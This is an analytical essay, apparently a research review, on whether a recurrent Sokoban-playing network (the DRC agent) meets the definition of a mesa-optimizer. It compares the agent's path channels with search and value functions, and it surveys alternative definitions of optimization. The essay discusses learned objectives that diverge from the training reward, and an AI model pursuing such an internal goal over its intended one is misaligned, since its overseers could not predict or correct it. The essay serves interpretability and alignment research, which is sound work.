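| Rule for what to expand | Lowest sum of moves made and estimated moves remaining | All active paths grow at once, straight ahead before turning | In part |
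| Value function for the final choice | Length of the finished path | Strength of activation, compared between directions at a square | Disputed |

The transition model is the clearest match, though it is less strict than the rules of the game. Taufeeque and colleagues write that the kernels strongly bias a growing plan towards valid moves, which is weaker than ruling out invalid ones. A kernel that extends a box's route by one square also doesn't check whether the player can reach the side of the box they need to push from. Some other part of the network must detect such conflicts, at least in the levels where the plan for the box changed after Bush and colleagues altered the player's planned path.

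A* has to choose which state to expand, because it expands one at a time. The DRC agent runs the same computation on every square at every tick, so it has fewer such choices to make. Its routes still tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every direction, as long as the box and target are no more than 10 to 15 squares apart. The researchers do not know which mechanism causes this.

The DRC agent differs most from A* in how it makes the final choice. A* returns a plan only after it finishes searching, whereas the DRC agent has to move after every third tick, whether or not its plan is complete, and the competition between directions continues throughout the level. The question of whether the activations that decide this competition amount to a value function falls under the definition's objective clause.

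### Routes for boxes and solutions for levels

Several findings support calling the process a search. The network can keep two routes for a box active until one suppresses the other, and it retracts paths that run into walls. The agent that Bush and colleagues trained also used extra ticks to revise its plans.

The main evidence against counting plan refinement as search is that the DRC agent doesn't represent future boards. A* stores the board as it would be after the first box has moved, so it can work out what the second box can do from there. The DRC agent's long-term and short-term channels preserve some information about the order of moves, but it builds the routes for different boxes largely separately.

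Suppose, for illustration, that each of four boxes has three possible routes. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 ways to combine the routes, and the agent can push the boxes one after another in 24 orders. That makes 1,944 plans, even without plans that switch between boxes partway. A search over whole solutions has to distinguish between these plans, since many of them will block a corridor. A network that handles each box separately has only twelve routes to track, but it needs another mechanism to make the chosen routes compatible. This may help explain why the agent kept trying to push two boxes onto the same target in one level.

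The network also doesn't hold finished plans side by side. Once one route for a box connects, it suppresses the unfinished alternatives, so the network usually doesn't complete them. A* stores a plan's score as a number in a variable, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues describe a plan's effective value in the DRC agent as an equilibrium that the activations settle into. Activation spreads in both directions along a route, and each of the three layers has its own version of the plan.

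These differences count against calling the algorithm classical search, but the definition of a mesa-optimizer is less strict. It allows partial plans, such as a route for one box. If the agent searches, it searches mainly over routes for individual boxes, and that would satisfy the search clause without a search over solutions to whole levels. This leaves open whether settling on a route counts as searching for one.

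### Three ways through a small maze

An invented maze has a start S, a target T, three junctions A, B and C, and a dead end D. Its corridors, with lengths in squares, run from S to A (2), S to B (3), A to C (2), A to D (2), B to C (2), B to T (6) and C to T (3). Three procedures can find the shortest route.

Four routes reach T without visiting any junction twice: S–A–C–T (7 squares), S–B–C–T (8), S–B–T (9) and S–A–C–B–T (12). The listing-and-scoring procedure writes down all four, measures them and picks the shortest, S–A–C–T.

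**Hill-climbing** keeps a single route and tries small changes to it. Suppose it starts with S–B–T, which has 9 squares. Replacing the direct corridor from B to T with a turn through C shortens the route to 8. Replacing B with A then shortens it to 7. No other small change makes the route shorter, so the procedure stops.

In spreading activation, a signal spreads from S along every corridor, one square per step, and marks the squares it passes. Dead ends send back a negative signal that erases the marks, and an established path suppresses signals that arrive later.

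| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 | The signal reaches A and continues towards C and D |
| 3 | The signal reaches B and continues towards C and T |
| 4 | The branch from A reaches C; another branch reaches D, and a negative signal starts back from there |
| 5 | The branch from B reaches C, where the path through A suppresses it |
| 7 | The path through A and C reaches T and suppresses what remains of the others |

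At step 7, the signal in the direct corridor from B to T still has two squares to go. All three procedures return S–A–C–T, but the last one never measures a route. It returns the shortest route because the signal along that route arrives first. The DRC agent is more complicated. It also grows routes backwards from targets, and the strength of a path depends on more than its arrival time.

The definition clearly covers systems that list possible outputs and score them. It must also cover hill-climbing, because Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer. So refining a plan instead of comparing many complete ones does not disqualify the DRC agent.

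Spreading activation is a harder case than hill-climbing, which at least scores its one candidate after every change. But breadth-first search works much like spreading activation. It explores squares in order of their distance from the start and returns the first path to reach the goal, without scoring any finished path. Textbooks treat it as a basic search algorithm, and Hubinger and colleagues say that planning algorithms are optimizers because they search through possible plans and pick ones that do well. Interpreting the definition to require a score for each complete candidate would exclude breadth-first search, which seems too strict.

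The DRC agent meets the search clause because it selects among representations of possible actions. Its activations represent pushes that it has not yet made, and changing them changes which pushes it makes. One could object that water poured in at S would also reach T first by the shortest route, without searching. But the water does not represent a route that anything will later follow. The comparison is a stronger objection to the claim that the agent has an explicit objective, since water has no representation of length either.

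### Whether the agent is a bundle of heuristics

A sceptic can accept the account of the mechanisms and still call the agent a set of learned heuristics, because every mechanism in the weights is a fixed local rule, such as continuing a path in a straight line or subtracting activation at a wall. Bush and colleagues themselves ask whether the agent's behaviour is "merely a result of complex learned heuristics".

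An agent that refines its plan by fixed rules could still be searching, because search algorithms also follow fixed rules. A programmer writes all of A* before it runs on any level, but A* is still a search because it generates candidates for the level at hand and rejects some of them. A learned heuristic compares no alternatives at run time, so it should behave differently from a search on unfamiliar layouts, at dead ends, and when it has more time.

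Levels unlike those in training are a better test than new levels of the usual kind, since heuristics that work on 900,000 levels will probably work on another similar one. The FAR.AI network found a route on a 20×20 board, four times the area of its training boards, and Bush and colleagues' agent formed routes in levels with extra boxes or no player. Rules that extend a path from square to square explain these results more easily than a store of familiar patterns does. The rules have limits, though, since the unmodified network fails on much larger boards.

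The behaviour at dead ends is better evidence of search. A heuristic for recognizing blocked corridors would keep the agent's plan out of them from the start. The DRC agent instead extends its plan into them and then retracts it, starting wherever the path fails. The intervention that blocked this retraction worked much less often in the short-term channels, where heuristics for avoiding deadlocks also use negative activation. Search and heuristics therefore seem to share a mechanism.

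The agent's improvement with extra time is weaker evidence of search, since dead-end filling also improves with extra time. Even the agent's need for more thinking steps in longer corridors could come from a rule that spreads a warning back from the far end, although such a rule looks increasingly like the third procedure in the maze.

Taufeeque and colleagues also examined four more networks trained from different random weights, labelling their channels automatically. Each network had between 28 and 36 channels for box and agent movements, covering both short-term and long-term plans, and kernels that extend plans forwards and backwards. Most also showed the winner-takes-all pattern. This consistency is evidence against a collection of unrelated tricks, which would probably have varied more between runs. However, the labels are only approximate, and all the networks share an architecture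 that favours local rules.

Some heuristics remain. The first version of the paper calls the unlabeled channels heuristics and describes them as sometimes important and apparently used on harder levels. The agent's choice of which box to push next may be another heuristic, since nobody has found a mechanism for it. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that a heuristic can influence the plan by adding activation to a path or subtracting it.

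Combining heuristics with search doesn't disqualify the agent. A* needs a heuristic estimate of the remaining distance, and AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, uses a learned policy to decide which moves to explore in its search. The published experiments don't measure how often heuristics determine which plan the DRC agent adopts, and how often competition between routes does. If heuristics usually decided the outcome in advance, the agent would still search, but the search would explain much less of its skill.

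### Look-ahead in a chess network

By contrast, the neural network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero looks ahead without clearly refining a plan over time. The engine normally combines this network with Monte Carlo tree search, but in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network alone. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It computes its move probabilities in a single pass, yet still reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess, an online chess site. Unlike the DRC agent, it learned from the results of a search, since its training data came from tree searches by an earlier model.

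The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of Leela could not. The best line in each puzzle has at least three moves: Leela's own, the opponent's reply and Leela's follow-up. They then made a small change to each position, chosen to affect Leela's preferred move a great deal and the weaker version's very little. Finally, they copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time.

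If Leela takes its follow-up move into account, the square where that move will end should matter more than most. In layer 10, replacing the activations at that square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares averaged only 0.55, excluding the changed square and the one where the first move ends.

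Jenner and colleagues also found a path by which this information reaches the current move. In Leela, which is a transformer, components called attention heads carry information between squares of the board. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the square where the follow-up ends to the square where the first move ends. Removing this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe could predict where the follow-up would end with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

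This is strong evidence of look-ahead along one line of play. But Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares different lines, a process they describe as "what one might call *search*". Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined this using 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two good first moves almost equal probability. Disturbing the square of one line's follow-up move often raised the probability of the other line's first move. The two lines therefore compete, and their later moves affect which first move Leela favors.

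Cruz also found weak traces of the seventh move in a line, but the attention heads that mattered varied with which moves shared a square and whether the line ended in checkmate. This specialization fits a set of learned patterns at least as well as a general search procedure, and Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke a newer Leela network's computation down into simpler features. For each of the network's two most probable moves, they collected the 100 features that most influenced its probability. The two sets shared about 13 features on average, an overlap of 7.05%. Switching off a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than features for the other move. The researchers conclude that the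 network reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

Scoring many options in parallel is not enough to count as search under the definition, because image classifiers also score many labels in parallel and the definition is not meant to cover them. The separation may also be partly due to Leela's architecture, since the output layer computes a move's score from the two squares the move connects.

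If Leela improved a plan from layer to layer, its ranking of moves should gradually approach the final one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) extracted a ranking after each layer and found almost no correlation with the final ranking until the last few layers. They also identified 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. When they repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles, look-ahead still worked. The late layers had shifted towards safer moves, and when the researchers reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

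In 97% of these failures, Leela's value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move it chose. Leela can therefore look ahead correctly, rate the result correctly and still play something else, because a learned preference for safety outweighs both. The DRC agent's plan seems to control its moves more closely. Several of its short-term path channels predict the next action almost perfectly, and researchers can watch a route grow, fail and be replaced by another before the agent acts. The experiments on Leela have found evidence of future moves and competition between lines, but no comparable sequence of attempts.

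## Whether value-like activations count as an explicit objective

The DRC agent selects among routes, but to count as a mesa-optimizer it must also select them using an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels provide one, because a path's activation strength works like a value function. Testing that argument requires knowing how an ordinary planner computes values.

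### How value spreads from a goal

A planner that knows the rewards and rules of a game can work out how good each state is with the Bellman update:

V(s) ← max over a of [R(s, a) + γV(s′)]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and γ is the discount factor. Value iteration repeats the update for every state until the values stop changing.

Suppose a box stands in a straight corridor with the player behind it and a target at the far end. Each push gives a reward of −0.1, the push onto the target adds 1, and γ is 0.97, as for the FAR.AI agent. The example leaves out the bonus for solving the level. All values start at zero.

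| Round | 4 pushes away | 3 pushes away | 2 pushes away | 1 push away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 3 | −0.29 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

The square next to the target gets its correct value, 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, in the first round. The next square gets −0.1 + 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.77 in the second, and correct values spread one square further each round. The final values fall with distance, so a planner that always moves towards the highest value takes the shorter of two routes, regardless of which it found first.

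Without the step cost and the discount, every square in the corridor would end with a value of 1. The final values would show that the box can reach the target, but not how far away it is. Distance would affect only how many rounds a square takes to reach 1, so a square four pushes away would take four rounds.

### Value iteration built into a network

*Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) built this update into a neural network. A convolution computes a value for each action at each square from the nearby rewards and values, and the highest action value becomes the square's new value. Repeating both steps K times gives K rounds of value iteration. Another part of the network learns to turn a picture of the board into a reward for each square, and a final part picks a move from the action values at the agent's position.

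The network learned by imitating shortest paths on grids with random obstacles, so it never received a reward. The reward map it learned was nevertheless strongly positive at the goal, strongly negative at obstacles and slightly negative everywhere else. It had acquired an objective that penalizes every step and can be plotted as an image. On 28×28 grids, the network reached the goal 97% of the time, compared with 74.2% for an ordinary convolutional network.

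The kernels in this design are the same at every square, so they cannot encode where the walls are. Tamar and colleagues observe that the network compensated by shaping its reward map. The DRC agent's negative activation at obstacles has a similar effect.

A value iteration network meets the objective clause as clearly as TreeQN does, because its reward map is separate from the routes it evaluates. The DRC agent's architecture has no such map, so the case that it has an objective depends on what its path channels do.

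### The case for a value function in the path channels

Taufeeque and colleagues find a counterpart for each part of value iteration. Boxes and targets add positive activation to the path channels, and obstacles add negative activation. The plan extension kernels spread both kinds along a path, so a dead end weakens the activation of the squares that lead to it, much as a low value would. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other, which serves the same function as the maximum in the Bellman update.

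Their interventions on the negative activation at walls and on the inhibition between directions both changed which plans remained. This supports the last two steps.

The researchers call the activations an analogue of a value function, and the differences are considerable:

| | Value iteration | Path channels |
|---|---|---|
| What the number describes | The return to expect from a state | A planned move and its strength |
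| Direction of spread | Backwards from outcomes | Both ways along a path |
| Length of a route | Lowers the value through step costs and discounting | Not measured, according to Taufeeque and colleagues |
| Equally good routes | Get equal values | The one that extends in a straight line tends to win |

The first difference makes the objective hard to isolate. A planner can store a complete description of a route and a separate, low score for it. In the DRC agent, the same number marks a push as part of the plan and determines whether the agent keeps the plan, so a route with a low score is also only weakly represented.

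The third may be overstated. Taufeeque and colleagues write that the path channels do not capture plan length "at all", but they also found that activation fades along the long paths of very large levels. If activation fell by a fixed fraction at each square, the fading would have the same form as discounting. On training-sized boards, though, fading does not stop the network from completing its paths, and nobody has shown that it makes the network favour shorter ones.

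### Two routes of 13 and 7 squares

An experiment in the same paper separates a route's length from the time it takes to form. In the test level, a box can reach its target by a path of 13 squares on the left or one of 7 squares on the right. Paths grow by one square per operation, so the network would normally complete the shorter path first, and the completed path would suppress the other. The researchers removed this advantage by writing both paths into the network's initial hidden state, each with only a few squares missing.

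| Missing from the 13-square path | Missing from the 7-square path | Path the network selected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13 squares |
| 3 | 2 | 7 squares |

In the first case, both paths reached the target, but the longer one arrived with higher activation. The researchers attribute this to the strong kernels that extend paths in a straight line. The longer path then suppressed the shorter one.

The long route is the wrong choice under the training reward. Its six extra pushes reduce the total reward by 0.6, not counting any steps the player needs to walk around the box at corners. If the last push solves the level, discounting widens the gap because the extra pushes delay the rewards for finishing. The short route would then return about 8.5 and the long one about 6.5.

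Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that in this level the network prefers the valid plan closer to completion over the shorter plan. The two trials also rule out an objective that gives each finished route a fixed score, unless it scores the two routes equally and something else breaks the tie. Both trials use the same two finished routes on the same board, but the network ranks them in opposite orders.

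Two trials on one level are weak evidence. A stronger test would also include a trial with two squares missing from the longer path and three from the shorter, and a level where the shorter route has the straighter finish. The network might still have a slight preference for short routes that the straight finish outweighed in the first trial. Because the researchers supplied most of each path, the longer one also avoided any fading that might have occurred as it grew.

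On ordinary levels, the time a path takes to connect is a good proxy for its length, so training put little pressure on the network to measure length separately. This proxy fails when a shorter route opens after a longer one has formed. That may be why Bush and colleagues' agent, a different network, sometimes kept its longer route after they removed a wall.

### Maze networks that spread signals without choosing

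A network can spread positive signals from goals and negative signals from obstacles without computing values. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier FAR.AI maze network that does something similar. The network marks the start and the goal as positive and dead ends as negative, then spreads both signals along the corridors. At a junction, it waits for signals from all but one corridor, then passes on a positive signal if any of them was positive and a negative one otherwise.

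*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains that this procedure works without evaluating how good a route is, because removing a dead end leaves the solution intact. The mazes in FAR.AI's experiment also had no loops, so each had only one route from start to goal and the network did not need to compare successful routes.

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran et al., 2024) tested a network of the same design, trained on loop-free 9×9 mazes, on mazes with and without loops. Without loops, the network solved every test maze up to 99×99 when it ran for 3,000 iterations. With loops, its accuracy dropped sharply, and running it for more than 30 iterations did not help. It often left entire loops in its answer. Dead-end filling makes the same mistake, because every square on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so it never counts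 as a dead end.

The network's output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 test mazes. But when Knutson and colleagues let the starting square have more than one open neighbour, the network's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would still have worked. They therefore describe the network as having approximately learned the algorithm. When they retrained networks on more varied mazes, including even a tiny fraction with loops greatly improved performance on mazes with loops, but they could not identify what the retrained networks had learned.

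The DRC agent does more than the original maze network, since it can pick one of two workable routes and suppress the other. Its training levels often had several routes to a target, so this ability was useful to learn. But the agent might choose whichever path forms first, without scoring either.

### What the agent represents and what it leaves implicit

One interpretation is that the agent has an explicit objective, to connect each box to a target by an open path, that differs from the reward. The network has channels that mark targets, and in the regression test these matched their labels with a correlation of 0.77, better than the path channels did. Obstacles weaken a path, and the network is more likely to select a path if it connects to a target. Hubinger's answer about the maze program with the mislabelled variable also supports this interpretation, because he took the objective to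 be whatever quantity the program maximizes when it selects.

Taken literally, however, that answer would make activation strength itself the agent's objective. Activation strength depends on whether a path works, but also on how straight its last few squares are and whether it arrived first. "Connect each box to a target" would then be an idealized description of what the agent selects for.

A sceptic could go further and say that the agent contains no objective. A map of the targets is information about the board, and a planner would need the same map whether its goal was to put boxes on targets or keep them off. The weights make connected paths stable and blocked ones unstable, just as surface tension makes a soap film stable when its area is small. On this account, the agent's preferences for workable plans and for short ones are both built into its dynamics.

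The soap film comparison applies better to the length of routes than to whether they work. When a path is blocked, a negative signal travels back along it. This signal carries information about whether a candidate plan has failed, and the network uses it to reject the plan. A soap film has no equivalent, and nothing known in the path channels plays the same role for length.

The evidence therefore best fits an agent that represents something close to a yes-or-no goal and leaves its preference for short paths implicit. This would also explain the experiment with the two seeded paths. Both paths connect the box to the target and so satisfy the goal, and the choice between them depends on arrival time and straightness.

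Even this limited goal is spread across the network. Target channels, negative signals at walls, extension kernels and mutual inhibition all contribute to it, and no component takes a plan and returns a score. The agent meets the objective clause only if "explicitly represented" is read loosely enough to include a criterion distributed in this way. The glossary's phrase, "internally-represented", seems to allow this, though the published experiments do not measure how closely a path's strength tracks its quality during ordinary play.

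An agent that ignores the step cost could still have a mesa-objective, since Hubinger and colleagues allow a mesa-objective to differ from the training reward. But a set of heuristics can also depart from that reward, so the mismatch does not show that the agent has a mesa-objective.

### The separate value output

The network's critic is trained as a value function. It estimates the return, which includes the penalty for every remaining step, so an accurate estimate has to reflect roughly how much of the solution is left. Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic probably estimates this by counting the active squares in the path channels.

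If they are right, the network measures the length of its plan only after choosing it, because no connection carries the value estimate back to the recurrent layers. Deleting the value output from the trained agent would not change any of its moves.

The DRC agent separates two tasks that TreeQN combines, estimating future reward and choosing between plans. Its critic estimates the reward but does not select plans, and the activations that select plans leave out part of the reward. Calling both of them value functions makes it easy to assume that these activations encode information that may be only in the critic.

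Researchers could test whether the critic counts planned squares by using the level with the two routes. They could seed the network with one completed path at a time and compare the value estimates. If the critic does count squares, its estimate should be lower for the 13-square path. The difference should be up to about 2 if the critic accounts for discounting correctly. That result would show that the hidden state contains information about path length, but the recurrent layers might still not use it when selecting a route.

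### The claim to have found a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues were calling the network a mesa-optimizer in 2024, before they knew about any of these mechanisms. In the paper on the weights, they say their work answers the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist "in the affirmative". They point to the network's internal planning process and its learned value function, which they say departs from the training reward in benign ways.

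The paper has become more cautious in how it presents the value function. The June 2025 version was titled *Interpreting learned search*, and its subtitle mentioned a transition model and a value function. The December version was titled *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The published abstract describes a "planning-like algorithm" and part of a learned transition model, but does not mention a value function. The body of the paper still includes the comparison with a value function and the claim about mesa-optimizers.

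In conference slides that show the same tension, Taufeeque and colleagues list "sort of a value function" among the things they can identify, and on the next line call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer". Under the original definition, the second claim depends on the first, so if the activations only partly qualify as a value function, the network may only partly qualify as a mesa-optimizer.

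### Regression inside a transformer

The word "agentic" in their claim distinguishes the DRC agent from an earlier candidate. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a transformer trained to predict the next item in a sequence learns to run an optimization algorithm as it processes the sequence. The transformer fits a small model to the sequence so far by reducing that model's prediction error, then uses it to predict the next item.

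An invented example shows what this involves. The sequence is 1, 2, 4, and the small model predicts that each number is Φ times the previous one. Its error on the sequence so far is

L(Φ) = ½[(2 − Φ)² + (4 − 2Φ)²]

At Φ = 0 the error is 10 and its slope is −10. Moving Φ against the slope with a step size of 0.1 gives Φ = 1, which reduces the error to 2.5 and predicts 4 as the next number. A second step gives Φ = 1.5 and a prediction of 6. Further steps approach Φ = 2 and a prediction of 8.

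Von Oswald and colleagues gave explicit weights for a simplified, linear transformer, proving that it can carry out this kind of optimization. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training can also produce such optimization. If the first items of the training sequences meet a certain statistical condition, a one-layer linear transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent on a least-squares error like the one above. Otherwise, it generally does not learn ordinary gradient descent on this error.

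Taufeeque and colleagues object that regression of this kind is "hardly agentic behavior", since the transformer only predicts and takes no actions in an environment. But the original definition covers a search through any space of possible outputs, whether or not the optimizer acts, and the possible values of Φ seem to qualify. Adding "agentic" narrows the claim to the kind of system that worries alignment researchers, but it doesn't make the DRC agent's objective any more explicit.

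The regression example also limits how strictly one can reasonably read the word "explicitly". A transformer that performs a gradient step need not compute the error itself. In the example, it could get from Φ = 0 to Φ = 1 by multiplying neighbouring numbers, adding the results and scaling by 0.1, since 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1. It would not have to compute the error before the step (10) or after it (2.5). Anyone who accepts that this transformer explicitly represents its objective cannot deny the same of the DRC agent merely because the agent lacks a component that outputs a score.

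The transformer still has an advantage because its objective is exact. Researchers can write down the error, calculate its gradient and check whether the network's updates follow it. Taufeeque and colleagues give no comparable function for the DRC agent, such as one that each tick of planning tends to increase. Without one, "connect each box to a target" summarizes what the planning usually achieves, and researchers cannot check it against the network's updates in the same way.

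## How the verdict changes under other definitions of an optimizer

Under the original definition, whether the DRC agent counts as an optimizer depends on how loosely one reads "explicitly represented". Other definitions raise different questions. On AXRP, Hubinger called the 2019 definition mechanistic and mentioned alternatives from Alex Flint and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Some alternative definitions are not based on a system's internals at all, and at least one has stricter requirements for them than the original.

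### The agent and the board as one system

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. Flint calls the larger set the basin of attraction. A ball in a valley qualifies, but balls bouncing around a billiard table don't, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest.

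His first example is a program that finds √2 by gradient descent. It repeats the update

x ← x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

Starting from x = 1, the first step gives 1.004, and further steps approach √2. If someone overwrites x with 3 while the program is running, the next step gives 2.916, and later steps bring x back down toward √2. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer after such a change. The basin of attraction is limited, since overwriting x with −1 would make this program converge to −√2 instead.

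In Sokoban, the system is the agent together with the board, and the target configurations are the solved boards. The FAR.AI agent reaches one from nearly all unseen ordinary levels. The other DRC agent found a new route when researchers blocked its planned one with a wall, and it usually still solved the level when they added steering vectors to its activations. The basin's limits are easy to identify here too, because a box pushed into a corner without a target square can't be moved out.

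Under Flint's definition, the DRC agent and its board form an optimizing system, as do FAR.AI's ResNet and its board. The ResNet has no memory between moves but does nearly as well on ordinary levels. Flint says a feedforward network that identifies faces is not an optimizing system. A similar network playing Sokoban would be part of one, because each of its moves changes the board it sees next. The definition doesn't distinguish a network that searches from one that uses heuristics, and Flint didn't design it to. He would rather drop the question of whether a particular component is an optimizer. He compares asking this about Filan's liver to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

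A later reviewer of Flint's post pointed out that his definition closely matches the standard mathematical notion of an attractor. The reviewer argued that the clause about disturbances adds nothing, since a system still inside its basin of attraction goes to the target by definition. The reviewer's more serious objection was that the definition leaves out learning. An agent, unlike a ball in a valley, can steer a whole class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it will be in. The DRC agent passes a modest version of this test, since the same weights handle layouts it has never seen, but all of them are Sokoban levels and it sees the whole board from the start.

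The reviewer also preferred a graded scale of outcomes to a sharp line between target states and the rest. Under Flint's definition, a level solved in thirty moves and one solved in fifty both count equally as reaching the target set, though they earn different training rewards. *Order-theoretic optimization* defines optimization more formally, using the mathematics of orderings, with the aim of proving general theorems that researchers can apply to particular AI systems. An ordering could rank the two solutions, but it would still describe the outcomes and not how the network reached them.

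### Goals without an explicit objective

Barnett (2019), in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, makes two objections to the original definition. The first is that humans don't meet it, because most of their optimization is implicit, even though they are supposed to be the prototypical mesa-optimizers, with evolution as the base optimizer. In the discussion below his post, he suggested that the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives for an action, and that heuristics do most of the narrowing before it selects one. The DRC agent is similar in that at most four directions compete at any square, and the plan extension kernels have already determined which of them are active.

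For his second objection, he describes a network trained in a game where going to the nearest key is a good proxy for earning reward. The network moves along a wall until a key comes into view and then heads for it. It only follows this rule, though an observer might think it was searching for ways to collect keys. The network could go wrong in a new environment in just the way alignment researchers worry about, but the definition would not cover it.

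Barnett proposes in the post that we discuss bad generalization directly, without mentioning mesa-optimizers. In the discussion he also suggested redefining the term using Dennett's intentional stance, so that a network counts as a mesa-optimizer if treating it as having goals is a good way to understand it, whether or not it searches. The DRC agent meets this definition, because "it is trying to get the boxes onto the targets" predicts most of its play. That description doesn't predict its attempts to put two boxes on the same target, or the way its plans fade on large boards, and explaining those takes some knowledge of the mechanism. Barnett expects that describing a system as an optimizer will generally be useful until one can look inside it, when more detailed models replace that description.

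He also reads "explicit" more strictly than most, requiring that the objective be easy to extract. The DRC agent probably fails that requirement, since even the analysis of its weights produced only a comparison with a value function.

One of the people who wrote the original definition replied that he was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that a trained system's own goals are in general distinct from the reward that shaped it. Another reader defended the focus on explicit optimization with an analogy about prisoners. An inmate who spends one hour a day planning an escape lives much like an inmate who never plans one, but a prison architect should group him with the inmate who plans all day. On this view, a system counts as an optimizer if explicit optimization accounts for a substantial part of what it does. That favours counting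 the DRC agent as one, since its skill is probably a mixture of search and heuristics.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) argues that people use "optimizer" for two different things. A selection process constructs a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again, and only its final output matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets a single attempt, and every adjustment affects which adjustments it can make later. Demski reads the 2019 definition as covering selection and excluding control, and he doubts that this was obviously the right choice.

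Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller because it can't take back a move in a real game, but it chooses each move by examining many possible moves. The DRC agent seems to be similar. It is clearly a controller on the board, and a more constrained one than most because so many pushes are permanent, but it is less clear whether it contains a selection process.

| Typical feature of selection | Inside the DRC agent |
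|---|---|
| The process constructs its options | Yes, as routes marked in the hidden state |
| It gets feedback on each option | In part: blocked routes weaken, but no known signal measures length |
| Trying one option leaves the others available | Often not: an established route suppresses its rivals |
| Only the final choice matters | No: the agent has to move after every third tick |

Demski doesn't treat any of these features as decisive. He counts game-tree search as selection even though it has only approximate feedback on its options. He also counts natural selection, which fails the last test because it improves organisms while they live with the results. One could fairly describe the DRC agent as a controller with a rough selection process inside it. A sceptic could call the planning itself control, because the activations correct one another step by step. Demski suggests that selection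 and control may be two ways of analysing a system, and that some systems need both kinds of analysis.

In the discussion of *Selection vs Control*, one reader proposed that every system that searches internally also optimizes something externally, in Flint's sense. Another replied that the search runs on the system's model of the world, so it may not optimize anything outside the system if that model is wrong. The FAR.AI agent's behavior on the 40×40 level supports this reply, because the routes it built faded before they connected.

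Demski (2021), in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, applies the distinction to trained networks. A *mesa-searcher* runs an internal optimization algorithm such as planning. A *mesa-controller* is any trained system that effectively steers towards an objective, by search or by cruder means. He arranges the possible strategies along a continuum:

1. brute-force search over many strategies
2. search guided by heuristics
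3. iterative methods that exploit a problem's structure, such as Newton's method
4. methods that compute a solution directly, such as calculus
5. decision trees
6. lookup tables

Demski declines to set a cutoff and would include them all. The DRC agent belongs near the second item, since it builds routes and discards some, while learned rules determine where the routes extend. It is certainly a mesa-controller. But Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that any highly competent policy is one too, so the term could be replaced with "competent policy". Demski then added the condition that the system must not be totally myopic, without settling what that means. An agent that plans moves up to about fifty steps ahead should meet this condition on any reasonable reading.

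The same post considers a third criterion of whether a system represents its objective explicitly, even if it never searches. Demski thinks this may turn out to be the more useful definition, because a system without an explicit objective has little reason to err consistently in the same direction. This definition would drop the search requirement, which the DRC agent meets fairly well, and keep the requirement of an explicit objective, which the agent has the most trouble meeting.

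### Direct and amortized optimization

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge (2022) borrows a distinction from statistics. A direct optimizer applies its computation to maximizing a particular objective, as the program that finds √2 by gradient descent does. An amortized optimizer has learned a mapping from inputs to solutions. A curve fitted to thousands of numbers and their square roots would be amortized, because the fitting is done in advance and using the curve takes one step.

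In reinforcement learning, Millidge's direct optimizers are planners that choose actions by assessing the utility of specific trajectories, and his amortized optimizers are model-free methods. The DRC agent is an amortized optimizer if classified by how it was trained, but its status is less clear if classified by what the trained network computes. The network rejects specific routes when they are blocked, but it doesn't assess their utility in any full sense, because the critic's estimate of the return isn't used to choose between them.

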